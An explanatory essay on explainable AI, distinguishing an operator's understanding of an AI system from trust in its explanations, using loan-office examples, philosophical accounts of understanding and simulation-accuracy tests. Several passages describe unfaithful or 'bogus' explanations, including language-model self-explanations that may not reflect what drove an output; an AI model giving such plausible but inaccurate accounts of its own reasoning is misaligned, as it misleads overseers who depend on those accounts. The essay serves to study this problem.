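# Testing whether an operator understands an AI system or only trusts its explanations

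## What is the difference between understanding an AI tool and trusting its explanations?

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to people. Organisations now use AI systems to help score credit, diagnose disease and decide on bail, and many of these systems are too complex for anyone to follow step by step. Developers therefore often put an explanation beside each output, hoping that users will both understand the tool better and trust it more. A person can come to trust a tool more without being any better able to predict what it will do, yet people tend to discuss the two hopes as if they were one.

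A hypothetical loan officer uses an AI system that recommends approving or declining each application. She makes the decision and is accountable for it if the borrower defaults. Next to the recommendation, her screen shows a heatmap that shades each field of the application form by how much it supposedly counted: existing debt in dark red, income in pale pink, years at the current address almost white. A colleague at another branch sees a short written reason instead, such as "Declined because existing debt is high relative to income." Both are operators, meaning people who use or oversee an AI system in their work but did not build it.

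After a few months, the officer feels that she understands the system. She may now be able to predict what it will recommend for a given applicant, and know which sort of applicant it gets wrong. That would be a working understanding, which is the ability to anticipate and handle a system's behaviour in the cases one's task brings up. (Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires, but their term "pragmatic understanding" is a near equivalent.) Or she may only have grown comfortable with the red and pink boxes. Her manager could not easily tell which, and the bank has reasons to want to know, including legal duties of human oversight.

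### Explanations and their kinds

Here, an explanation is anything shown to a person to account for a system's output or for how the system generally works. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the American defence research agency DARPA, uses a stricter definition. It counts material as an explanation only if it has explanatory value for a particular person, which depends on her knowledge, situation and goals as much as on the material. This definition is sensible, but it rules out explanations that don't improve the reader's understanding, which the looser definition allows.

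The officer's heatmap is a feature attribution, an explanation that marks how much each part of the input counted towards the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered most, and point out that this reading assumes the parts contribute independently of one another. They do not endorse the assumption, and it may not hold in lending. A debt of £20,000 may be harmless on a large salary and ruinous on a small one, but a single shade of red on the debt field cannot show that the debt's effect depends on the salary.

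AI tools can produce written reasons in different ways. A bank's software might use a template to turn attribution scores into a sentence. It might use a separate text generator that learned from explanations people wrote. Or the system may itself be a language model that explains its own answer, which is called a self-explanation. The officer's colleague sees much the same sentence in each case and cannot tell which process produced it.

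Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global one describes how the system works in general. A global explanation might tell operators that the system weighs debt against income, does not consider savings, and was trained on very few self-employed applicants. According to Mueller and colleagues, people learning a tool tend to want global explanations, while people in the middle of a case tend to want local ones. They also doubted that exploring single cases is always enough to understand the whole system. Many researchers favour explanations that draw a contrast, such as "this applicant would have been approved with £3,000 less debt", because they are simpler than a full causal account and give the operator something to check.

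### Five things that are easy to run together

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what drove the output. It concerns only the explanation and the system, not the operator. Researchers can measure a heatmap's faithfulness by erasing the parts of the input it marks as most important and checking whether the output changes. If the officer's system still recommends declining after someone blanks out the debt field, the heatmap may be wrong to mark that field dark red.

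Faithfulness is easily confused with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives these as the two usual perspectives for evaluating explanations. Suppose the applicant's postcode drove the recommendation to decline. The explanation "Existing debt is high relative to income" would then be unfaithful, even if it were true of this applicant and an excellent reason for turning him down. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that separates describing how a model reached its decision from giving a sound argument for the correct answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, use the term "bogus explanations" for the extreme case of high plausibility with no faithfulness. The officer cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful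 by examining it more closely. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning just by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Demonstrated understanding is the understanding a person shows on a test. The usual measure is simulation accuracy, the share of test cases in which she correctly predicts the system's output. She may have to predict the output for a new application (forward simulation), or how the output for a known application would change if, for example, the income were £5,000 higher (counterfactual simulation).

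Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things the officer might understand. *f*(*X*) is the right answer on application *X*, here whether the borrower would repay; *g*(*X*) is the system's recommendation; and *z*(*X*) is an error marker that equals 1 where *f* and *g* disagree and 0 where they agree. The officer has her own rough idea of each, and forward simulation compares her idea of *g* with the real one. She could score perfectly and know, for instance, that the system declines everybody with less than a year in their job, without knowing whether that rule is a mistake. Chen and colleagues argue that existing explanations mostly derive from *g*, so by themselves they can improve only her understanding of *g*. To spot errors, she also needs to know something about the task, for example that nurses on rolling contracts change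 jobs often and seldom default.

Felt understanding is a person's own judgement of how well she understands the system, and researchers measure it by asking her to rate it. It is different from trust, but some questionnaires mix the two. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used the Trust in Automation questionnaire, which includes an "Understanding/Predictability" subscale in the total trust score. An officer who feels that she understands the system will therefore get a higher trust score, regardless of what she thinks of its advice.

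Trust is a willingness to depend on the system, and the standard way to measure it is a questionnaire. Most definitions add that the person must have something to lose. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) goes further and argues that trust doesn't exist without perceived risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task reveals nothing. The loan officer meets this condition because she has to deal with any bad loan.

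Reliance is what the operator does with the system's output. The simplest measure is how often she accepts its recommendation. When the recommendation is a number, researchers can use "weight of advice", which is how far she moves from her first estimate towards the system's figure, divided by the distance between the two. If she first plans to lend £10,000, the system suggests £6,000 and she settles on £8,000, the weight of advice is 0.5.

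Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, give the main reason to separate reliance from trust, which is that an attitude makes a behaviour more likely but does not determine it. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect reliance. The officer may distrust the system and still accept its advice because it is Friday and there are thirty files left. They also note that researchers have used "trust" to mean both the percentage of machine predictions that people followed and answers on a survey scale, which makes it hard to tell whether two papers on "trust" disagree or measured different things.

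Relying on a system often is also different from relying on it well. Say the system is right on 90 applications out of 100 and the officer accepts all 100 recommendations. She makes 90 good decisions but shows no discrimination, the ability to accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) name the two ways of failing at this: overtrust, relying on the system when it is wrong, and disuse, refusing to rely on it when it is right.

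An operator's good decisions are no evidence that an AI system's explanations are faithful, meaning that they accurately describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that labels texts and highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others. Their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be false as an account of what the model did.

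### Trusting the system and trusting its explanations

The officer can also trust the recommendations and the heatmap separately. She might think the recommendations are sound but that the heatmap doesn't show how the system reached them. Or she might think the heatmap is accurate, notice that the postcode field is always dark red, and stop trusting the system as a result. The explanation is then useful because it lowers her trust.

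*Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction* (2020) treats the explanation interface as something people can trust in its own right. That trust needs its own grounds, which the operator seldom has. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) notes that anyone who accepts an explanation has to trust the developer that it accurately represents how the system operates. A vendor's argument that a product is trustworthy because it is explainable fails for the same reason. Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, call the argument questionable, since explanations can mislead or fail to inform, and even a good one can be a good explanation of a bad system. Misplaced trust in an explanation becomes dangerous when it carries over to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful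 explanation, and takes that explanation to be the model's reasoning.

### When trust is warranted

The officer's trust in a system is distinct from the system's trustworthiness. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues define trustworthiness relative to a "contract", which states something the system is supposed to do, such as assess salaried applicants correctly or treat applicants from different districts alike. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The officer's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness would change the trust.

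The definition suggests a test in which an evaluator measures the officer's trust, makes the system better or worse without telling her, and measures her trust again. Suppose the bank swaps in a model that makes twice as many errors, but the heatmap looks as crisp as before. If her trust doesn't change, she was probably trusting the heatmap. This holds even if the original model was excellent, in which case her trust would have matched the model's quality by luck and still been unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate, in the sense of matching what the system deserves, without being warranted.

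The test is hard to run in lending because borrowers take months or years to default. An officer whose trust depends on the system's record would have nothing to react to during a short trial, so the trial would wrongly mark her down.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the system actually reached its output and finding that the process matches one's idea of how such a decision should be made. This requires a faithful explanation that the operator can follow. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour and doesn't require any view of its reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses.

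### Understanding without trust, and trust without understanding

Since extrinsic trust is possible, understanding and trust can vary separately. Each of the invented operators below is a recognisable type.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| **High understanding** | A loan officer who can predict the system's recommendations for salaried applicants, has compared them with two years of repayments, and accepts them with little hesitation | A radiographer who knows that her scan-reading tool mistakes surgical clips for tumours, can tell in advance which scans will set it off, and checks every alert herself |
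| **Low understanding** | A hospital pharmacist who cannot foresee what her dose-checking tool will flag, but depends on it because the hospital audits its errors every month | An insurance claims handler who has never worked out what the fraud detector responds to, and ignores it because a colleague called it useless |

The radiographer has little trust in her tool because she understands it well. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues would call this warranted distrust and consider it desirable, since it lets people get some use from an imperfect system. A vendor who surveyed her trust would record a failure. The claims handler would give similar answers, but he dismisses the detector's good alerts along with the bad.

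A single score for trust is admittedly crude. Visser and colleagues favour treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that a person can have high levels of both and pursue a tool's benefits while watching for harm. They concede that researchers have rarely tested this idea empirically. People also trust a tool for some jobs and not for others. The radiographer may be content with the same software on patients who have never had surgery, so her place in the table applies only to one contract and one range of cases.

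The pharmacist is the harder case for anyone who thinks people should understand a tool before they trust it. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends her with an account called computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. On this account, the signs of reliability, such as performance metrics and the competence of experts, lie outside the algorithm, so nobody has to look inside it.

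Trusting an explainer may also be unavoidable. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explaining as a search. The explainer knows *N* concepts, one of which needs explaining, and shares *K* of the others with the listener. He tries his concepts one at a time until he finds a shared one to build on. When every concept connects to every other, the expected number of tries is *N*/(*K* + 1). With 1,000 concepts, that is 100 tries if they share 9 and 10 tries if they share 99. Each try takes time, so an honest explainer and a willing listener may both sensibly give up before they find the link, leaving the listener to trust the explainer or do without. The model's assumptions also favor explanation, because communication is perfect and the listener accepts any chain of links, however long.

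But Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute for understanding. Someone who has only trusted a result cannot adapt it to a new situation or pass it on properly. They also worry that if people come to trust a language model because of its glib explanations, they will ask for fewer explanations in the future.

The pharmacist's trust is reasonable as long as the audits are good and cover the kind of prescriptions she handles. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. If the hospital opens a children's ward and the auditors have only checked adult doses, she will trust the tool as before, and she does not know it well enough to notice that anything has changed.

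## What counts as a working understanding?

The hospital pharmacist could learn to predict which prescriptions her dose-checking tool will flag, find out why it flagged a particular one, or study how its makers built it. She can do any of these without the others, and philosophers and XAI researchers disagree about which of them count as understanding.

### Why Páez gave up on explanation

Andrés Páez argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that researchers in the field should have been looking for ways to help people understand opaque models instead of looking for explanations of them.

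His argument starts from what philosophers of science call factivity, the condition that a statement explains an event only if the statement is true and the event happened. Without this condition, the old theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston would count as a good explanation of fire, although no such substance exists. To meet the condition, an explainer needs access to the real causes of the event or to the laws that govern it.

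Páez then argues that nobody has this access to an opaque model such as a deep neural network. A person could examine all the training data and weights (the numbers the network learned in training) and still not be able to trace one decision to particular causes. The bank's developers could truthfully describe the loan system's general design and purpose, but that would not explain why it recommended declining one applicant. If understanding required a true explanation, nobody could understand such decisions.

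Páez concludes that understanding must have other sources, and that some of them need not be strictly true. He calls such representations "true enough" for a purpose, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. An underground map, for example, distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, which helps make it easy to read. It must show passengers the right lines, stations and interchanges, but even then it would be useless to an engineer planning a new tunnel.

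For an AI system, the map might be a surrogate model, which is simpler than the opaque system and roughly reproduces its behaviour. Suppose the bank gives the loan officer a decision tree with five questions. It matches the system's recommendations for nearly all salaried applicants but often fails to match them for self-employed ones. The tree does not accurately describe what the system computes, but she can use it if she knows where it fails. Páez requires a surrogate to fit the original closely enough, come with clear information about its limits, and be comprehensible to its intended user.

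The claim that true explanations are out of reach is the most doubtful part of the argument. Páez says in a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, that nobody can verify a network's weights because there is no direct access to its hidden layers. The loan officer has no such access, but developers who hold the model can normally read every weight and recompute any output. Páez's better reason is that the weights do not correspond to anything on the application form, and that the effect of changing one field depends on the values of all the others.

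Páez's chapter replies to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argued in 2021 that a full list of the weights and inputs explains an output, however hard the list is to follow. Páez objects that such a list describes one artefact and lacks the generality of a scientific law. Even if the list counts as an explanation, several million numbers would not help the loan officer, so Páez's practical conclusion still holds.

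Páez also thought that focusing on understanding would clarify how explanation relates to trust. He argued that a person can have an accurate system and a clear explanation and still not trust the system, in reply to researchers who had argued that people need an explanation of a decision before they can trust it. He uses "trust" to include deciding to accept an output and act on it, so the word covers reliance as well as attitude. Trust in this sense depends on a person's interests, goals, resources and aversion to risk. Two loan officers who understand the system equally well may reasonably differ in whether they trust it if one loses her bonus whenever a borrower defaults.

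He concludes from considering what trust involves that there is "no simple correlation between explanation and trust", but he offers no measurements. Explanations could still raise trust on average, even if stakes and temperament also matter.

### Three kinds of understanding

Páez distinguishes understanding why a model made a particular decision, understanding the model as a whole, and understanding it functionally. Understanding the whole model, which philosophers call "objectual" understanding, means grasping how its parts depend on one another. Functional understanding means knowing what the system is for and which inputs go with which outputs, without knowing what happens in between. For example, an alarm clock beeps because a circuit has connected the buzzer to the battery, but also because its owner wanted to wake at seven. Someone who knows only the owner's reason has a functional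 understanding of the beep.

Páez argues that understanding a decision is a local form of understanding the model. His example is a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming. The man knows why the earth is warming, but he cannot say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures, because he knows nothing about how the atmosphere works. The loan officer is in the same position if she knows only that the system declined someone because of his debts. To say whether a higher income would have changed the result, she needs to know something about how the model treats debt and income together.

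Most philosophers hold that understanding why something happened requires a true account of its cause. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a man who thinks vandals burned down his house, when the real cause was faulty wiring, doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who works out why a bridge collapsed using Newtonian physics, which is strictly false.

The two examples are less alike than Páez needs them to be. Newtonian physics is only very slightly wrong about the bridge, but the homeowner is completely wrong about the one thing he wants to know. A loan officer who believes that debt drove a decision, when the applicant's postcode did, makes the same kind of mistake as the homeowner. Páez's case for useful simplifications therefore does not justify unfaithful explanations, and he wants surrogate models to be as faithful as possible.

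He finds functional understanding insufficient for three reasons. The first is dataset shift, where the cases a system handles in use come to differ from the data it was trained on. A person who knows only which inputs have gone with which outputs cannot tell whether the model has captured a lasting pattern or one that held only in the past. Second, he thinks methods aimed at functional understanding tend to cater to what users expect, and so to oversimplify. Third, when an unexpected decision harms someone, a record of past accuracy does not help determine who is to blame. He compares relying on functional understanding to trusting an oracle, though in a footnote he allows it where little is at stake, as with film recommendations.

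*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) illustrates a similar distinction with a light switch. A person with a functional mental model knows that flipping the switch turns on the bulb, while a person with a structural model knows that the switch closes a circuit and can apply this to other circuits. Someone with only the functional model can use the light for years but won't know where to look for the fault when it stops working.

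Páez also dismisses learning by trying out inputs, saying that it yields only generalisations with a weak basis and that genuine "what if" reasoning needs knowledge of how the model works. This is hard to reconcile with his view earlier in the same paper, where he treats adjusting an input and watching the effect as a source of causal knowledge, and the ability to bring a system into a desired state as a sign of understanding. An officer who has varied one field at a time across thousands of applications has a broad basis for her generalisations, whatever she believes about how the model works.

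### Whether Páez changed his mind

Páez presents *Axe the X in XAI* as a development of his 2019 view, and the main addition is that understanding is a matter of success in use. He takes this from philosophers of science such as Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that a person who understands something can say correctly what would happen if conditions were different. She may also be able to repair it, improve it, profit from it or game it. Ylikoski adds that we judge someone's mental picture by how well she performs, not the reverse, which means researchers can test for understanding.

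Páez has changed his account of how to tell that someone understands much more than his view of what produces understanding. He still thinks that understanding can rest on models that are not strictly true, and still prefers surrogates of the whole model to explanations of single decisions. He complains that a statement such as "you would have been approved with £3,000 less debt" explains how to change the output but not why it changes. However, he now views the word "functional" more favourably. He describes a surrogate as a tool that captures the functional similarities its user cares about, and says that understanding a function means being able to manipulate the features to get a desired result. He also wants the surrogate to be "causal enough" to show how the features depend on one another, so he still does not accept the oracle.

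Páez's new criterion fits awkwardly with his earlier preference for surrogate models over explanations of single decisions. If success is what counts, an officer who learned from such explanations and now answers "what if" questions correctly understands the system as well as one who studied a surrogate. Experiments would then have to show which method works better. Páez cites one by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), in which counterfactual explanations didn't help people identify the factor behind the system's advice or predict its advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped with the first task but not the second. These results count against the explanations he dislikes but only weakly support the alternative.

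### Understanding as a set of abilities

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) base their account of understanding on abilities. They want a conception that several disciplines can share, that suits different users, that researchers can measure, and that shows how understanding contributes to goals such as fairness. They do not claim to define understanding. They sort the abilities into six clusters, which the table illustrates with examples from the loan office.

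| Ability | What the person can do | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what an output signifies | Read "0.82" as an estimated risk of default |
| Assessing | Judge when an output is inadequate | Notice that a recommendation to decline makes no sense for a surgeon with no debts |
| Predicting | Estimate the output for a given input | Foresee that the system will decline a nurse on a rolling contract |
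| Intervening | Find the change that would produce a chosen result | Work out how much smaller a loan the system would approve |
| Explaining | Give the causes of an output, or describe how the parts work together | Tell an applicant what led to the recommendation |
| Designing | Specify the components of a system that meets set requirements | Build a scoring rule that is accurate and treats districts alike |

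The abilities tend to become more demanding down the table, though Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. The order isn't strict, since a programmer may be able to explain how the system reached a recommendation without knowing enough about lending to assess it. An experienced lender may also recognize an absurd recommendation without having predicted it. Chen and colleagues similarly separated knowing when a system is wrong from knowing what it will recommend.

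Working understanding relies mainly on the abilities to predict, assess and intervene. Speith and colleagues stress that explanations should not always aim for the most demanding abilities. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess one decision, while an auditor checking a whole system for fairness needs to assess its statistics and predict whether its outputs will stay fair.

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding more simply, into comprehension and enabledness. Comprehension is knowing that something is so, and a person can put it into words. Enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something, and part of it may be impossible to put into words. Each can be shallow or deep. A person with deep comprehension and deep enabledness has what the paper calls agency, the ability to control a situation flexibly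 for her own ends.

Buschmeier and colleagues apply the scheme to an invented customer who requests a loan on a bank's website. The system rejects her request and offers counterfactual explanations. She asks about her income, the amount and the term of the loan, and discovers that small changes to several of them may do more than a large change to one. As her comprehension grows, she becomes better able to predict the decision. Páez distrusted this sort of trial and error, but the customer does learn how the inputs work together. Buschmeier and colleagues point out that she must already know how to read a counterfactual and how to explore systematically with it.

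### Understanding for a purpose

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, keep the word "explanation" and define a good one by what it enables its audience to infer. In a given conversational context, a phenomenon is explainable to the extent that an explainer can give an audience information that enables them to draw the inferences about it needed for the purposes that matter in that context. There is therefore no fact about how explainable a system is until someone specifies the audience and the purpose.

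Páez had already objected to definitions like this, writing that the word "explanation" loses its definite meaning if people use it for anything that aids understanding. But the disagreement is largely about the word, since he and Nyrup and Robinson all judge the material by whether people understand the system better after seeing it.

The purpose need not be the user's own. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a man called Mo who says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks down, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there. Mo knows as much about the fridge as before, but his purpose is now repair. Whether Jill understands the fridge in Mo's sense depends on whether she can repair it, even if she doesn't want to.

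A software vendor and a bank manager could both say that a loan officer understands an AI system, when the vendor means that she can read the screen and the manager means that she can catch the system's mistakes. Nyrup and Robinson recommend asking who needs to understand the system and why, which inferences they must be able to draw, what information those inferences require, and who will supply it. They mention a hospital tool for detecting sepsis whose developers found that clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. The clinicians did not want to know what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause.

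### Three hard cases

A trainee at the bank memorises what the system recommended for 300 past applications. If her examiner tests her on those files, she gets full marks, but if he raises one applicant's income by £5,000, she has no basis for predicting the new recommendation. On every account here, she lacks understanding. Speith and colleagues discuss similar cases, in which one person parrots an explanation and another predicts by luck, and deny that either has the ability in question. They suggest asking people to put an explanation in their own words or to predict the outcomes of various altered cases. Luck is a particular problem when a system has few possible outputs. If it approves 80 per cent of applications, a trainee who always answers "approve" will be right 80 per cent of the time.

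Memorising is harder to dismiss when a person can memorise everything the system does. A hypothetical triage tool that asks three yes-or-no questions has only eight possible combinations of answers. A nurse who has memorised the output for each combination can predict everything the tool will do unless someone changes it. If her purpose requires only prediction, Nyrup and Robinson's definition gives no reason to ask more of her, though by Páez's 2019 standard her understanding is merely functional.

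An underwriter with ten years' experience of the loan system can predict its recommendations at a glance and is nearly always right, but she can't state the rule she follows. Experiments have also found people who predict accurately while stating a wrong rule. Buschmeier and colleagues compare such a person to a native English speaker who always chooses correctly between "I walk" and "I am walking" but can't explain the choice. They describe the speaker as having deep enabledness with shallow comprehension. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that deep enabledness requires deep comprehension, and they treat cases of one without the other as rare. Their own example suggests that such cases are common wherever people learn by long practice. They also note that comprehension can decline as a skill becomes automatic, so the underwriter may once have been able to state some of what she now does by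 habit.

Speith and colleagues would credit the underwriter with being able to predict but not to explain. Páez's 2019 paper also partly supports counting her as someone who understands. He accepts that a person can understand a planet's apparent backward motion by watching a mechanical model of the solar system, even if they can't put an explanation into words. So all of these accounts allow some understanding without putting the rule into words. The underwriter would fall short only if her job included giving applicants reasons.

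The last case is a developer who helped to build the system. He can describe its architecture, training data and learning method, but he cannot predict what it will recommend for a nurse on a rolling contract. Nyrup and Robinson describe a similar person, who has read an authoritative textbook about computers but cannot use it to work out why a computer has broken down. They would be reluctant to say that this person understands computers. Buschmeier and colleagues call this kind of learning inert knowledge, and suggest that the person may lack practice or not recognise when the knowledge applies.

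Speith and colleagues put designing at the top of their hierarchy, but they say that training a black-box model does not count as designing, because a designer has to be able to specify how the system works. Training the model therefore does not put the developer at the top. The developer may be able to retrain or repair the system, which the underwriter cannot do, but of the two, only the underwriter has a working understanding for deciding on loans.

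### Whether prediction needs a grasp of reasons

Critics of the abilities view would say that the underwriter has a knack rather than an understanding. Speith and colleagues consider a version of this objection adapted from Krishnan's 2020 work on interpretability. It holds that being able to do things with a system is a consequence of understanding it, not what understanding consists of. A person could grasp something perfectly and be unable to show it, for example because she lacks the words. Speith and colleagues grant that this may be so, and that on a demanding philosophical view, tests of ability are fallible signs of understanding. They reply that abilities capture enough of the concept to be useful, and that when a task requires someone to explain or intervene, a grasp she cannot act on is not enough.

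The operator's task determines which abilities she must have, and this answers much of Páez's case against functional understanding. His point about accountability shows that some operators must be able to explain why a system produced an output, so their jobs require that ability too. His point about dataset shift concerns the ability to predict. An operator whose predictions fail when the applicants change was never able to predict the system's behaviour across the cases her job might bring, and a test that included unfamiliar cases could reveal this.

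But whoever draws up the list has to know what the job will involve, and jobs change. Before the hospital opened its children's ward, a test for the pharmacist would probably have covered only adult prescriptions. She would have passed if she had learned by habit which of those the tool flags, but that would not have helped her predict how it handles children's prescriptions. If she had known that the tool compares each dose with a normal adult range, she could have foreseen that it would let through doses far too large for a child.

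## How is a person's ability to predict an AI system tested, and do explanations improve it?

A bank could use a forward or counterfactual simulation test to find out whether its loan officer can predict what its AI system will do. Whether the result measures her understanding of the system depends on which loan applications the bank picks, what she sees beforehand, and what her score is compared with.

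### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers tended to judge interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed stricter evaluations, in which researchers could watch experts use a system in their real work, give lay people a simplified task, or compute some property of the explanations without involving anybody. They also described the two main versions of the simulation test, which is a simplified task. Simulation tests cost less than experiments with loan officers or doctors, but the people who take them usually have no experience of the job and nothing at stake.

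In forward simulation, a person's answer counts as correct if it matches what the system does, even when the system is wrong. For example, if the system would mistakenly decline a nurse on a rolling contract, the correct answer is "decline".

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's (2017) version of counterfactual simulation, people name a change to a known input that would produce a chosen output, such as a cut in the loan that would turn a refusal into an approval. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to do on a large scale. Under Speith and colleagues' scheme, the 2017 version tests the ability to intervene and the 2020 version tests the ability to predict. Researchers now also apply the 2020 version to language models, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

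### Running and scoring a test

The hard part is to separate what the explanations taught a person from what she would have worked out anyway. Hase and Bansal ran their forward test in four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's output but no explanation.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, which gave a baseline.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
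4. They predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again.

Participants could not look at the examples while predicting, and they never saw an explanation of the model's output for an input they were tested on. The counterfactual test had only two rounds. In both, participants saw an input, its correct answer and the model's output, and they predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output.

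The score is simulation accuracy. If *g*(*x*) is the system's output for an input *x*, and *g*ᴴ(*x*) is the person's prediction of it, then over *n* test inputs:

simulation accuracy = (number of inputs where *g*ᴴ(*x*) = *g*(*x*)) / *n*

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose the loan officer predicts 30 of 50 recommendations correctly before seeing any explanations, and 36 of 50 afterwards. Her accuracy rises from 60 to 72 per cent, a gain of 12 percentage points. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, instead divide the later accuracy by the earlier one and call the result the utility of the explanation, which in her case is 1.2. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent has the same utility, although the gain is only 10 points.

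The final score of 72 per cent means little without the 60 per cent baseline, because some systems are so regular that anyone can predict most of their outputs after seeing a few examples. An evaluator who reported only the final score would credit the explanations with correct predictions that people could have made without them.

Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after showing them explanations. They argued that the explanations must have caused any improvement, since nothing else had changed between the tests. Colin and colleagues criticise this design because participants also saw the examples and attempted the same questions a second time. They gave explanations to only some participants, so that nobody's score benefited from having already taken the test.

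### Scoring well without understanding the system

An explanation can reveal the output that a person is supposed to predict. LIME, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested, approximates a system's behaviour around a single input with a simple weighted sum and shows the weights. Their LIME display also included the predicted output, so anyone who sees it for the input being tested can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had explained and tested the same inputs. Colin and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a heatmap only encodes the output. People would predict perfectly from it without learning anything about how the system works.

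Testing people on inputs they haven't seen explained solves most of this problem. Colin and colleagues also withheld the explanations during the test, so participants had to apply whatever rule they had picked up in training. But they let participants look back at the training examples, because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had struggled to remember what they had learned.

The other danger is that the person solves the task herself and never thinks about the system. Suppose a tool labels scans "tumour" or "clear" and is right on 90 out of 100. A consultant who has never used the tool can read all 100 correctly. If she is asked to predict the tool's outputs and gives her own readings instead, she will match it on the 90 scans it gets right, so her simulation accuracy will be 90 per cent even though she knows nothing about the tool.

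To prevent this, the examiner can balance the test set so that the tool is wrong on half of it. The consultant then matches the tool on 50 of 100 scans, which is no better than chance.

The radiographer from the earlier example knows that the tool mistakes surgical clips for tumours. If she too reads scans perfectly, and clips cause eight of the tool's ten mistakes, she scores 98 per cent on the ordinary set, compared with the consultant's 90. On the balanced set, clips cause 40 of the 50 mistakes, so she scores 90 per cent and the consultant scores 50. Balancing therefore widens the gap between them from 8 points to 40.

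Even on a balanced set, a person can score well without understanding the tool. A student who reads most scans well but, like the tool, mistakes clips for tumours would score 90 per cent just by giving his own readings. The baseline test detects this because he would also score 90 per cent before seeing any explanation, so his gain would be zero.

Hase and Bansal used both safeguards. They included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs of each kind, so participants could not score well by always giving the same answer. They also made participants answer every question, because some explanations are rules that cover only a narrow range of inputs, and people who could skip the other inputs would look more accurate than they were.

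In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether an image classifier would label each picture as being about baseball. They chose the pictures so that the classifier was right on 14 out of every 20, so anyone who always gave the true label would score 14. One group saw only the pictures. These participants could tell baseball from other sports about 98 per cent of the time, but in the final block of 20 they predicted the classifier correctly on only 12.8 pictures on average, fewer than if they had simply reported what they saw.

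A second group also saw the four pictures most similar to the one in question, as measured by the classifier's internal features. This group averaged 14.3 out of 20 in the final block, 1.5 more than the other group. That is a useful gain and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the score is barely better than a strategy that requires no knowledge of the classifier would achieve. Participants in this group did better when more of the neighbouring pictures belonged to the class that the classifier chose, so some of them may have been inferring the answer from the neighbours' classes. They also got worse at recognising baseball themselves, from 98.9 per cent correct in the first block to about 93 per cent in the later ones.

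### Knowing the task and knowing the model

Chen and colleagues' distinction between the right answer *f*, the system's output *g* and the error marker *z* helps show what has gone wrong in these cases. If each input to a yes-or-no question is a point on a map, the *task decision boundary* is the line that separates the inputs whose right answer is yes from the rest, and the *model decision boundary* is the line the system draws. *Model error* is the area between the two lines. The consultant knows only the task boundary, but she scores well on an ordinary test set because the two lines run close together.

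Chen and colleagues expect people's own knowledge to matter most in what they call emulation tasks, such as recognising objects, where people already know the right answers and developers train the system to reproduce them. In discovery tasks, such as predicting who will reoffend, people do not know the right answers. Lending is a discovery task, so a loan officer cannot rely on knowing who will repay to predict the system's output. Her hunches about risky borrowers may still happen to agree with the system's predictions.

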